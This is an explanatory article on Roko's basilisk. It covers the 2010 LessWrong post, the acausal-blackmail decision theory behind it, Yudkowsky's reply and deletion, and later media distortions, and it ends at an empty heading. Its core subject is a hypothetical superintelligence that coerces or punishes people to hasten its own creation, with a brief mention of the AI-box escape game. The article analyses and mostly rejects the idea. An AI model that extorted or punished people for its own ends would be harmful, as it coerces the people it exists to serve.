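# Yudkowsky's angry reply to the Roko's basilisk post, and how he later explained it

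## What Roko posted in July 2010

Roko's basilisk is the idea that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who knew it could exist but did not do enough to bring it about. A user named Roko proposed the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied with a furious comment, partly in capitals, in which he called Roko an idiot, and then deleted the post. Many people quote the comment as proof that Yudkowsky believed in and feared the scenario, but he has since written that he never thought it would work.

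People still argue about the basilisk. Liron Shapira introduced the thought experiment as one that "made Eliezer Yudkowsky freak out" in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, a March 2025 podcast episode with Roko as the guest. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 blog post, called the belief "even more unhinged than it sounds" and traced it to Yudkowsky's website. Yudkowsky's reply makes little sense without Roko's post, which assumed a lot of background that LessWrong readers already had in 2010.

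### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong is a community blog. Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) that anyone with a few points of "karma" (votes from other users) could publish there. Nobody else had to agree with a post for it to appear. Yudkowsky founded the site and was one of its first bloggers, so many of its regular topics came from his interests.

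He had also co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a research organisation that depended on donations and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The day before the famous post, Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. One commenter there described the institute's eventual purpose as "to create a Friendly AI for real", not just design one.

Friendly AI (FAI) is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that reliably pursues good ends by human standards. One difficulty is specifying those ends so that a machine cannot satisfy them in some grotesque way. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, which he described in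 part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster".

Yudkowsky explained the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred chooses A, but there is a good sense in which he wants B, and a helper who knows where the diamond is and hands him A has not helped him. CEV applies the same reasoning to all of humanity, on much harder questions, and the AI acts on the results where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree.

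CEV is a procedure for finding out what to do, and not a list of permitted and forbidden acts. That left room to argue about what the procedure would produce, which is where Roko came in. (Yudkowsky had added a note to the paper to the effect that it went out of date within two days, though he thought the text still close to the mark. The editors of *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, write that people were still discussing CEV as the plan for Friendly AI in 2010.)

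### Cooperation without contact

The other half of Roko's argument came from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Its standard puzzle here is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and without consulting each other, to cooperate or to defect. LessWrong's own wiki article on the basilisk, which the Alignment Forum also carries, has these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
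|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
| **You defect** | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Defecting earns you $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Defecting pays better either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

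Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. Both copies will make the same move, so you each get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect, which makes cooperating better. Causal decision theory (CDT), which the wiki's editors call the most popular theory among working decision theorists, still recommends defecting. CDT is based only on the effects of your choice, and because your choice does not cause your copy's choice, it treats the two as independent.

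The match does not have to be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same move as you with probability *p*. If you count that correlation, cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars on average and defecting is worth *p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 − 14*p*. Cooperating is worth more once *p* is above 0.625. At *p* = 0.9, cooperating is worth $9.00 and defecting $2.40. The result therefore depends heavily on how well each player can predict the other, which matters later for Roko's argument.

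Timeless decision theory (TDT) was Yudkowsky's attempt to handle such cases. An agent that follows it takes account of other agents whose decisions correlate with its own because they run the same or related reasoning. Two TDT agents can cooperate in the one-shot dilemma, provided that each knows the other follows TDT, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Yudkowsky had not yet worked the theory out formally in 2010. (The cryptographer Wei Dai developed a successor, updateless decision theory or UDT, which behaves the same way in the cases that follow.)

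The players don't need to meet for this reasoning to work. *Acausal Trade*, another LessWrong wiki article, describes two agents that cannot interact at all, one of which may live in the other's future. They may not even know of each other, in which case each has to estimate how likely such an agent is to exist and what it would want. If each can still predict the other well enough, each can do something the other values, expecting the other to do the same. This is called "acausal" trade because neither side's action causes the other's.

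### From trade to threat

Roko noticed that the same reasoning seems to work for threats. The Alignment Forum article gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives earlier than Bob and knows his exact source code before anyone has built him.

Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice reads his code. If she is also certain that Bob will one day exist, knowing what he would do appears to force her to pay. Bob has then extorted money from someone who may have died before he was switched on.

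Whether the trick works depends on how Bob makes decisions. Suppose he follows CDT. By the time he exists, Alice has already paid or not paid, and he can't change that. Punishing her would use up resources and gain him nothing, so he would not do it. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

Suppose instead that Bob follows TDT or UDT. Alice predicts Bob's decision by running through his code, so in effect she has a copy of him in her head. The copy decides whatever the real Bob decides, and Alice acts on the copy's decision. Bob can then reason, like the player who faces his own double, that if he is the sort of agent that punishes, the copy is too, and Alice will give in. Carrying out the threat no longer looks like a waste. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works without any contact because the victim and the blackmailer predict each other.

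The wiki's editors say only that the blackmail *seems* to work. Nobody has formally shown that TDT or UDT agents give in to such threats, and if Alice reliably ignored blackmail, Bob would have no reason to try it. The example also assumes that Alice has Bob's exact source code, which no human has. Yudkowsky later made both points.

Others had the idea before Roko. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, had written in March 2010 about "acausal blackmail" as an implication of the version of TDT that Yudkowsky had described at an SIAI workshop. According to the same article, people inside SIAI were discussing something like the basilisk by July, when Roko was an intern there.

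### The post of 23 July

Roko led up to his argument with *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, in which he argued that people who give heavily to efficient causes suffer socially for it. The benefit of a large donation is spread thinly over billions of strangers, who do not notice it, while a few friends, partners and children lose out and retaliate. Roko called this the "altruist's burden". His main example was someone in the movement to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) whose partner wanted them to do less of this work for the sake of the relationship. In RationalWiki's more lurid version, partners threaten to dump donors for giving away the couple's money. Roko's surviving text has only the milder version, which is a reason to treat RationalWiki's paraphrases of the post that Yudkowsky deleted with some care.

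Roko published that post the next day, 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Its text survives in copies outside LessWrong. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler's study of the affair as a kind of implicit religion, cites the copy on RationalWiki.

In the central passage, Roko considered a "positive singularity", in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, is Friendly, and ends up as a "singleton", a single agent in control of the world. He raised "the ominous possibility" that this AI may have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. He thought CEV might do this "if it were an acausal decision-maker".

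In the example, Alice stands for the donors and Bob for the AI. The AI's motive comes from its benevolence. People die every day that a Friendly AI does not exist, so an AI that weighs harms against benefits might accept some cruelty to a few donors if that meant being built sooner. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". His scenario fails unless two separate claims are both true: that the extrapolated wishes of humanity would approve of such a threat, and that the threat could reach backwards in time.

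In this scheme, the people who care most about existential risk are the worst off. Anyone who ignores the risk cannot respond to the incentive, so the AI gains nothing by threatening them, and they get to enjoy the good future. For many of those already working on the problem ("say, the least generous half"), the same future could be "a living hell". People who had thought about this very argument were likelier targets, because they had a better chance of modelling the AI in their heads, as Alice models Bob. Roko wrote that someone who thought of donating more out of fear would give the AI even more reason to punish them. The post itself looked harmful because, on Roko's premises, reading it made a person a likelier target.

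Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone could take a punishing CEV seriously enough to act on it. He answered that the idea had badly frightened someone at SIAI, who had "terrible nightmares" about it and did not want to be named. This is second-hand testimony about one unnamed person, and is little evidence of what anyone else at the institute thought. Yudkowsky quoted Roko's sentence at the start of his reply.

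The "trick" in the title was Roko's way out for individual donors. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Roko suggested buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate all the winnings. Some version of the donor would win and give away a fortune, which should count as the donor's side of the bargain, while most versions would lose only the price of a ticket and could stay on good terms with their families. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

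Roko drew a different lesson for the people who might build the AI, and he stated it most clearly in the discussion under the post. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would sooner send a mob to storm the gates of SIAI than raise money for it. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

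Roko argued that if people build a superintelligence based on CEV, it may torture those who donated too little, and he concluded that they should not build one. He was not asking for donations, but in many later retellings the conclusion is that everyone should donate.

Roko seems to have believed the danger was real. Some months later, after leaving the forum, he wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500.

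### The word "basilisk"

The basilisk of European legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford brought it into science fiction in his 1988 short story "BLIT", about images that crash the human mind the way bad data crashes a program. A terrorist sprays one of these images on walls while wearing goggles that blur his view of it. After his arrest, he dies in his cell when his memory reconstructs the pattern from the blurred glimpses. The story led to the wider use of "basilisk" for an especially direct kind of information hazard, or infohazard, that harms people merely because they have seen or understood it.

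In a comment on the original post, the LessWrong user jimrandomh compared Roko's argument to Langford's image. In the months after the deletion, people mostly wrote of "the Forbidden Post". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, another user, cousin_it, was the first to write "Roko's basilisk", in early 2011. In his July 2010 reply, Yudkowsky called what Roko had described "blackmail" and did not use the word "basilisk".

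## What the comment says, and the deletion

Yudkowsky replied in the comment thread under Roko's post of 23 July 2010. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* doesn't give the hour of the reply. It says the deletion came "within four hours", which could be counted from the post or from the reply, so the comment probably dates from 23 July or the day after. It quotes only the comment's first few paragraphs and leaves out Yudkowsky's reasons for the ban. The Alignment Forum article has a much fuller text.

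Yudkowsky's comment opens by quoting Roko's lines about the nightmares at SIAI. He then wrote that he didn't usually talk like this but would make an exception. James Felton's March 2025 IFLScience article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, runs the two passages together, so that Yudkowsky appears to be reporting the nightmares himself rather than reacting to Roko's report of them.

### Thinking "in sufficient detail"

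Yudkowsky's message to Roko began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He continued in capitals, "YOU DO NOT THINK IN SUFFICIENT DETAIL ABOUT SUPERINTELLIGENCES" considering whether to blackmail you. Such thinking, he wrote, is "THE ONLY POSSIBLE THING WHICH GIVES THEM A MOTIVE" to follow through.

This sounds like superstition, but there is an argument behind it about what makes a threat worth carrying out. Some invented numbers help here (Yudkowsky gave none). Suppose that carrying out a threat costs the blackmailer 1 unit, and that the victim's compliance is worth 10. Let *p* be the chance that the threat changes what the victim does. If we count the cost against every threat, the blackmailer gains 10*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 10%. At *p* = 50% the blackmailer gains 4 units per threat, and at 5% it loses half a unit. (If the blackmailer pays only when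 the victim refuses, the threshold is slightly lower, at 1 in 11 or about 9%.)

A victim who always ignores threats brings *p* down to zero. So does a victim who cannot model the blackmailer, because an acausal threat works only through the victim's own prediction of the blackmailer. Alice, who has Bob's source code, would notice if Bob were the kind of agent that never punishes, so his real policy affects her choice. Someone with only a vague picture of a vengeful AI could not tell whether the real AI would punish. They might be frightened enough to comply, but they would be just as frightened if the real AI never punished anyone, so it gains nothing by punishing.

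On this reasoning, a superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only if its victim has an accurate mental model of it, and fear alone is not enough. Yudkowsky was telling people not to build such a model.

He then described "an obvious equilibrium" in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own policy. If victims never give in, a blackmailer loses 1 unit each time it carries out a threat and gains nothing. Victims lose nothing by having a policy of ignoring threats if nobody makes any.

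Even if ignoring blackmail is enough, Yudkowsky still told people to avoid thinking about it, because the theory was unfinished. "Until we have a better worked-out version of TDT" and a formal proof, he wrote, it should just be obvious that you don't think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. I read the ban as a temporary precaution for people who could not yet be sure that they would ignore blackmail, or that ignoring it was the right policy.

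The equilibrium also depends on telling blackmail apart from trade, which is harder than it looks. A baker who keeps the bread until you pay and a mugger who will hit you unless you pay both make their conduct depend on yours. LessWrong users discussed this problem in December 2010 in *Best career models for doing research?*, a thread that began with a question about academic careers and moved on to the deleted post. One user, who had raised the problem in the deleted discussion, still didn't know how to distinguish blackmail formally from other kinds of bargaining. The natural test is whether the other party's proposal leaves you worse off than the status quo. Another user defined the status quo as roughly what the players would do if they gave no weight to later rewards and retaliation, but saw no reason in game theory to treat threats that fail the test differently from other threats.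 That user suspected that people wanted a definition under which resisting blackmail would be rational.

The Alignment Forum article says that a credible commitment never to give in is probably the best general response. It adds that nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, so Yudkowsky's "obvious" was a judgement he could not yet back with a theorem. Even so, RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes his line about the equilibrium to reassure readers who are anxious about the basilisk.

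Yudkowsky next wrote that if any acausal trade could benefit both sides and was worth doing, it was "exactly the sort of thing you leave up to an FAI" (a Friendly AI). He added that people would probably have the FAI cancel out the effects of anyone who acted under "true rather than imagined blackmail". With the invented numbers, this cuts the value of compliance from 10 units to zero, so no threat is worth making, however likely the victim is to give in. Roko had cast the Friendly AI as the blackmailer, but Yudkowsky, without remarking on the change, had it protect people from blackmailers.

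### The reasons for the ban

In the same comment, Yudkowsky announced that he was banning the post and gave two reasons. The first was to stop it giving people "horrible nightmares", which applies whether or not any AI ever blackmails anyone.

Yudkowsky's reason (b) was to avoid giving "distant superintelligences a motive" to carry out their threats against anyone foolish enough to model them closely. He added that he doubted whether anyone dumb enough to do this knew the sufficient detail, and then, in brackets, "I'm not sure I know the sufficient detail." By his argument, the threat works only on someone who has an accurate model of the superintelligence, so if no such person existed, the post was not yet putting anyone at risk. The remaining risk was that somebody would work out the missing detail later, perhaps with help from a public thread where clever people were trying to improve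 the argument. Yudkowsky did not say this in the comment, but reason (b) makes most sense if this is what he meant.

Yudkowsky sounds much more alarmed in the lines that follow. He wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened to see people clever enough for that who could not "KEEP THEIR IDIOT MOUTHS SHUT". He blamed their desire to sound intelligent in front of friends, and called the post "STUPID". The complaint only makes sense if Roko had come up with a dangerous thought, or at least come close. These lines support the view that Yudkowsky was afraid better than the earlier passage in capitals, which is mostly an argument about incentives.

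The comment ends with a parenthesis for readers who had no idea why he was using capital letters about something that "just sounds like a random crazy idea", and who might worry that he was as crazy as Roko. The gist was that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences more reason to blackmail people by doing "extremely evil things", and that people should be "EXTREMELY CONSERVATIVE about NOT DOING" the sort of thing Roko had done. This is the easiest part of the comment for an outsider to follow. It keeps the word "potentially" but omits the equilibrium and the doubt that anybody knows the sufficient detail, so newcomers who skipped to it saw the warning without most of its qualifications.

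Yudkowsky treated some acausal blackmail as possible and worth guarding against. He distinguished true blackmail from imagined blackmail, wanted a future Friendly AI to counter the true kind, and gave the risk of blackmail as one of his reasons for banning a post.

The blackmailers in Yudkowsky's comment are several "distant superintelligences" that do "extremely evil things", whereas Roko's was a single benevolent AI in our own future. Yudkowsky did not write that a Friendly AI, or an AI based on CEV, would torture anyone, and he did not mention CEV after the opening quotation from Roko. He may have had another part of Roko's post in mind, since according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the post also discussed acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches of the quantum many-worlds.

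But he didn't write that Roko was wrong about CEV either. Someone who read only this comment in July 2010 could not tell whether he had dismissed that part of the argument or accepted it. A better clue is an objection he made to Roko's scenario itself, elsewhere in the original discussion. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which cites a screen capture, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko had postulated his. For example, an AI that punished people for donating would cancel out the incentive from one that punished them for not donating.

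In the December thread, *Best career models for doing research?*, Yudkowsky said explicitly that the post "was, in fact, wrong" and that a correctly programmed Friendly AI should pose no threat. A user then asked whether he knew more decision theory than he had disclosed, or would reject any theory that led to such unpalatable results. The question was fair, because he had admitted in July that the proof didn't exist yet.

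### The deletion and the second notice

Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it, and left a second, shorter notice. The best copy of the notice is in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which cites a screen capture. The Alignment Forum article doesn't include it. The wording therefore comes from a site hostile to Yudkowsky, but it fits what he had already written, including the emphasis on distress to readers.

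He began by saying that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". That alone, he wrote, was reason enough to close the discussion, even if "all issues discussed" turned out to be false, which he thought was "hopefully the case". He asked people to stop discussing the topic, warned that he would ban further comments on it, and appealed to their common sense: "With sufficient time, effort, knowledge, and stupidity it is possible to hurt people. Don't." He signed off with "KILLTHREAD", a custom from an older mailing list called SL4.

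The claim about damage goes further than Yudkowsky's first comment, in which he wanted to prevent nightmares. He now said that people who had read the post had been harmed, but he gave no names or numbers. Roko's anecdote is not evidence about readers of the post, because the person in it was frightened by the idea before Roko published it. RationalWiki's editors write that some commenters complained that reading the post had made them likelier targets. Some distress is therefore plausible, but the complaints don't show how much there was or how serious it became.

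The word "hopefully" also suggests that Yudkowsky was not certain everything in the discussion was false. But "all issues discussed" covers a long thread about acausal trade and blackmail in general, and he could have been unsure about some of that while thinking Roko's particular AI was impossible. The notice does show that he was willing to defend the ban without assuming that any of it was true.

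The deletion also removed the counterarguments. Rob Bensinger stressed in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that other LessWrong users did not generally accept Roko's arguments. Commenters objected that punishing past decisions would only waste the AI's resources. RationalWiki's editors, who agree with Bensinger on little else, also describe the deleted comments as full of refutations, and think people who were already frightened would have been better off reading them.

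Roko had been defending his position in the thread. When someone objected that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, he answered "Why so small?" and added that the stakes could outweigh even those odds, because 10<sup>50</sup> lives depended on the outcome. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving that many would save 10<sup>41</sup> lives on average. With numbers this large, this kind of calculation seems to justify almost any sacrifice at almost any probability, which is a good reason to distrust it.

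### The argument among users

Roko left LessWrong after the deletion and removed all his other posts and comments from the site. Users then argued about the deletion in an open thread that July. Many of them had never seen the post.

One user wanted the post restored and didn't blame Roko for taking his other contributions down. The user asked why someone's work should be deleted over an infinitesimal and far-fetched chance of an AI going wrong. Another replied that the stakes were so large that a post was almost certainly not worth keeping if it raised the chance of a bad AI by even a trillionth of a percent.

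The obvious trouble with that reply is that nobody can measure a trillionth of a percent, and a third user doubted that anyone could even tell whether the effect was positive or negative. Deleting posts for such a reason made the community look paranoid. This would make its work harder, and so might itself raise the chance of an unfriendly AI. Others pointed out that without very solid reasoning the same excuse could justify nearly anything. The angriest critic asked what would stop people who thought like this from killing a million others if their probability estimates favoured it, and wondered whether Yudkowsky and his movement were a bigger danger than unfriendly AI. (The critic later conceded that this last remark was nonsense, meant to provoke a response.)

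By this point, many users in the open thread were debating whether a blog post could make an AI more likely to turn out unfriendly, which Yudkowsky hadn't written. He had warned that the post might give superintelligences a motive for blackmail, and that it upset people. One user who had read the post thought the worry about unfriendly AI was relevant. Another described one danger that was unlikely but extremely bad, and a lesser one that, judging by the post itself, had already happened. These two dangers match the reasons in Yudkowsky's comment much better.

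Some people believed the post was dangerous without judging it for themselves. One user who had seen the original thread reported that Yudkowsky had called the post dangerous, and believed him because he knew far more about AI. Another urged people to stop reading the open thread and put part of the warning in a simple letter-substitution cipher, which probably made readers more curious.

The question of trust came up again in December, in *Best career models for doing research?*. One participant believed that Yudkowsky was honest but not that he was always right, and wanted the community to discuss the matter thoroughly before deferring to him. Someone replied that thorough public discussion defeats the purpose, because anyone who understands why an idea is dangerous has already learned the idea. This is a real difficulty with any information hazard, and it also means that outsiders can't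 check whether a moderator has made a mistake. Here Yudkowsky made the final decision on what to delete. At least one user in the thread had found out that their comment on the subject was gone only by checking.

Roko came back and joined the same thread under the name "Formallyknownasroko". By then he favored secrecy. In the passage Felton quotes in *Roko's basilisk*, Roko told a curious user that "three people all of whom think it is a bad idea to spread this" were giving the same advice, and that two of them had at first thought it was fine. That month he also wrote that he would have taken the post down himself if Yudkowsky had asked.

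He regretted more than the one post. He wished he had never followed the link that first led him to transhumanism (the movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits) and from there to the singularity. He wrote that he had acquired "the tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm" through a moment's carelessness. He granted that the probability of harm was small, but "not a very small one", and put it at about 1 in 500. He concluded that anyone who still wanted to know more after this warning deserved what they got.

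The 1 in 500 estimate is Roko's, not Yudkowsky's, and Roko gave no calculation for it. He was also unhappy about much more than the basilisk at the time. In *Best career models for doing research?* he said he was seriously disappointed by what he had learned in five years of studying these subjects, including time at SIAI and Oxford. He wrote that most people were irrational and selfish, that those who tried to help bore the whole burden, and that the future was "an impending train wreck".

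## How the comment came to be read as proof of fear

LessWrong banned the subject for a little over five years, until October 2015. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, moderators periodically deleted whatever discussion had built up, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". Users hinted at the topic, or discussed what journalists had written about it. About two and a half years into the ban, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where people could talk freely, but the RationalWiki article complains that he kept telling his opponents they were wrong without giving his reasons.

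The rebuttals were gone too, so anyone who heard that LessWrong had suppressed a terrible idea could not go there and learn that most users had rejected it. For several years, RationalWiki was the main source on the affair.

### The protest of December 2010

The user waitingforgodel threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001% every time a moderator censored a post or comment. About seven weeks later, in December 2010, Yudkowsky deleted something. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel reported carrying out the threat twenty minutes after the deletion.

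The user threatened to send one email, or perhaps make a phone call, for each deletion. The messages would promote a law that would appeal to the conservative right and, in the user's view, make the first superintelligence less likely to be friendly. Other users calculated that, with 6.79 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 6,790 deaths on average, not counting future generations. But that chance, 0.0001%, was only the user's guess, and it's hard to see how one email could raise the risk that much.

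waitingforgodel denied that this was blackmail, and compared it to a fine for driving without a seat belt. Yudkowsky ignored the threat, which is what his July comment had told people to do with blackmail.

The replies to the protest also show that readers had reacted differently to Roko's idea. One user said it was the only thing they wished they didn't know. Another had read it and was "unscathed". A third had found it "just really silly" and thought this was a common reaction. Someone else thought the danger from decision theory was extremely unlikely, but that the effect on some readers might alone justify the censorship.

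One of the most distressed users in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* did not take the post seriously at first. The "severe mental trauma" came after the user read about the censorship and saw how seriously others treated the idea. The user still thought the argument failed, and attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety, depression and isolation. In this case, the ban seems to have contributed to the kind of harm Yudkowsky wanted it to prevent.

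### RationalWiki's version

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to delete it to protect everyone's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that," referring to Yudkowsky and the other rationalists on LessWrong. The editor had inferred this belief from Yudkowsky's own comments.

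RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article. The site's editors write that distressed LessWrong readers had been emailing them for help with an idea they couldn't discuss on LessWrong. The person who started the article has said that these readers knew the idea was silly but worried anyway, and that the emails stopped after it was published.

In a copy from March 2021, *Roko's basilisk* describes Yudkowsky as angry ("hit the roof") rather than frightened, and it does not say that he believed in the basilisk. It states that neither he nor LessWrong advocates the basilisk as true, and it quotes one of his denials. The editors complain that he and the site accept almost all of the premises. That is fair to debate, but it is a different claim from the one in the anonymous edit.

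### Slate, Business Insider and xkcd

David Auerbach brought the story to a general audience on 17 July 2014 with his Slate article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". A wargaming forum has a full copy in a thread titled *Roko's Basilisk*. The scholar Beth Singler lists the article in the references of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, along with RationalWiki pages.

Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky "reacted with horror" and that he censored the topic because he believed the idea itself was dangerous. Auerbach didn't claim that Yudkowsky expected the basilisk to exist. His explanation is close to the one in Yudkowsky's 2010 comment and more careful than many later retellings.

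Auerbach is less reliable on why the idea would be dangerous. He argued that people who commit themselves to timeless decision theory make the blackmail more likely, because a rational AI would see that it works on them. Nobody has shown that the theory requires people to give in, and Yudkowsky told them in his comment to ignore all such blackmail. Auerbach also described Roko's AI as "somewhat malevolent", but Roko worried about a benevolent one. Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the basilisk requires, but he didn't name any.

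Business Insider covered the basilisk in August 2014 and drew the moral that "You better help the robots make the world a better place", although Roko had concluded that people should not build this kind of AI. Rob Bensinger explained the mistake in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. Someone who says "if P, then Q" may be arguing for Q, or that P must be avoided because Q is unacceptable. Bensinger suspected that other sites had repeated RationalWiki's description of the basilisk as an argument for giving money, and that this repetition then seemed to confirm the description.

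In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. The hover text mentioned Roko's basilisk. Readers who searched for the phrase would probably have landed on RationalWiki, which was "pretty solidly on top" of Google's results, according to the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*.

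Yudkowsky responded to the comic with a long comment about RationalWiki. Alexander Wales, whom RationalWiki quotes, said that twelve paragraphs about a site nobody had brought up was poor damage control. In *Todays xkcd*, the user Punoxysm blamed Yudkowsky's original reaction for spreading the idea and damaging LessWrong's reputation. Punoxysm explained the reaction by saying that "he takes these ideas very seriously". So even some people on LessWrong thought he had been seriously worried about something.

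### What the quotations leave out

Auerbach's quotation from the 2010 comment skips three paragraphs, and the forum's copy has no ellipsis to mark the gap. In 2018, The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* quoted even less, going straight from the insult to the phrase "genuinely dangerous thought".

| Passage in Yudkowsky's comment | Slate, 2014 | The Conversation, 2018 |
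|---|---|---|
| The insult to Roko | kept | kept |
| The capitals about thinking "in sufficient detail" | kept | cut |
| The advice to ignore all acausal blackmail | cut | cut |
| The suggestion to leave useful acausal trades to a Friendly AI | cut | cut |
| The reasons for the ban, and the doubt that anyone knows enough to be at risk | cut | cut |
| The line about "a genuinely dangerous thought" | kept | kept |

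Without the reassuring passages, Yudkowsky seems to call Roko an idiot for revealing something that really could hurt people. Slate's readers also could not tell that Yudkowsky's advice conflicted with Auerbach's explanation of timeless decision theory.

But the cuts also remove some of the best evidence that he saw a real danger, his reason (b) for the ban, which concerned the motives of distant superintelligences. Someone trying to prove that he was afraid would have had good reason to keep it. The simplest explanation is that journalists wanted a short quotation and kept the most dramatic lines.

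### How one person's nightmares became several breakdowns

Roko had written about one worried person at the Singularity Institute. By 2012 a rumour about a breakdown was circulating, and Nitasha Tiku repeated it in an article for BetaBeat, the New York Observer's technology site. Auerbach published his version two years later. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong included another by October 2021, and a blog called The Daily Omnivore gave one in a November 2023 post titled *Roko's Basilisk*.

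| Date | Source | Who suffered | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Roko's post | one person at SIAI | "terrible nightmares" |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky's deletion notice | "at least some readers" | "actual psychological damage" |
| July 2012 | Tiku | a reader | a nervous breakdown, according to rumour |
| July 2014 | Auerbach | "several LessWrong users" | nightmares, and "the point of breakdown" |
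| October 2021 | Wikipedia | some readers | nervous breakdowns |
| November 2023 | The Daily Omnivore | users | "nightmares and mental breakdowns" |

The last three all give Yudkowsky as the source of the claim. He did write about harm to more than one reader in the deletion notice, and *Redux*, a post on the science writers' blog The Last Word on Nothing, quotes the same words. But he didn't mention breakdowns in the notice. Auerbach seems to have combined it with Roko's nightmares, and perhaps with the rumour, and attributed the result to Yudkowsky. *Roko's basilisk*, an undated article on the website Grunge, cites Slate for the milder claim that the post caused "uproar and stress in users".

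LessWrong users argued about Wikipedia's sentence in October 2021. One said that nobody could get it removed without a specific denial from Yudkowsky. A former Wikipedia administrator replied that a claim needs good evidence to be in the encyclopedia at all, and that none of the three sources cited for this one supported it. The administrator traced the claim back through Tiku's rumour to Roko's one worried person, but left out the deletion notice, which made the sentence look more baseless than it was. The administrator also granted that both interpretations fit the text of Yudkowsky's 2010 reply.

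Wikipedia's separate article on the basilisk has changed too. One version, which other sites have copied, says Yudkowsky reported that users "panicked". By late 2026 the article mentioned only one person with nightmares, and attributed that report to Roko. It added that people had later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential. It still states that Yudkowsky called the basilisk "a genuinely dangerous thought", although he was writing generally about how clever you have to be to come up with such a thought.

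The late 2026 version also has a new problem, which favours Yudkowsky. It describes his harsh reaction to the post and then goes straight to objections to the basilisk that he published on Reddit in 2014, so a reader could easily think he had made them all in his first reply.

### How many people worried

Gwern, a longtime LessWrong user, wrote that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected without knowing any such people. After the Slate article, another user guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, while a larger number avoided it just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Both users knew the site well, but neither had counted.

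The best numbers come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that 142 people (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. RationalWiki's editors took this as a sign of continuing concern, though they noted that the respondents were self-selected.

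The survey also asked people the longest they had spent worrying about the basilisk. Of the 804 who had worried at all, 711 (88%) chose an hour or less. Thirteen had worried for a month or longer, including four who chose "years".

Far fewer people accepted the argument. Seventy-five respondents (5.1%) called it correct, and another 339 (23.1%) called it correct but thought, for other reasons, that its conclusions didn't apply. Eight of the 75 had said they didn't know what the basilisk was. A few per cent of people also tend to answer "yes" to absurd survey questions, so probably fewer than 75 respondents sincerely believed the argument.

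None of this shows how many readers were upset in July 2010. Of those who said where they had read the argument, only about a fifth named Roko's post, and nearly as many named RationalWiki. By 2016, the ban or the press coverage could have made people anxious.

### The critics' case and Bensinger's answer

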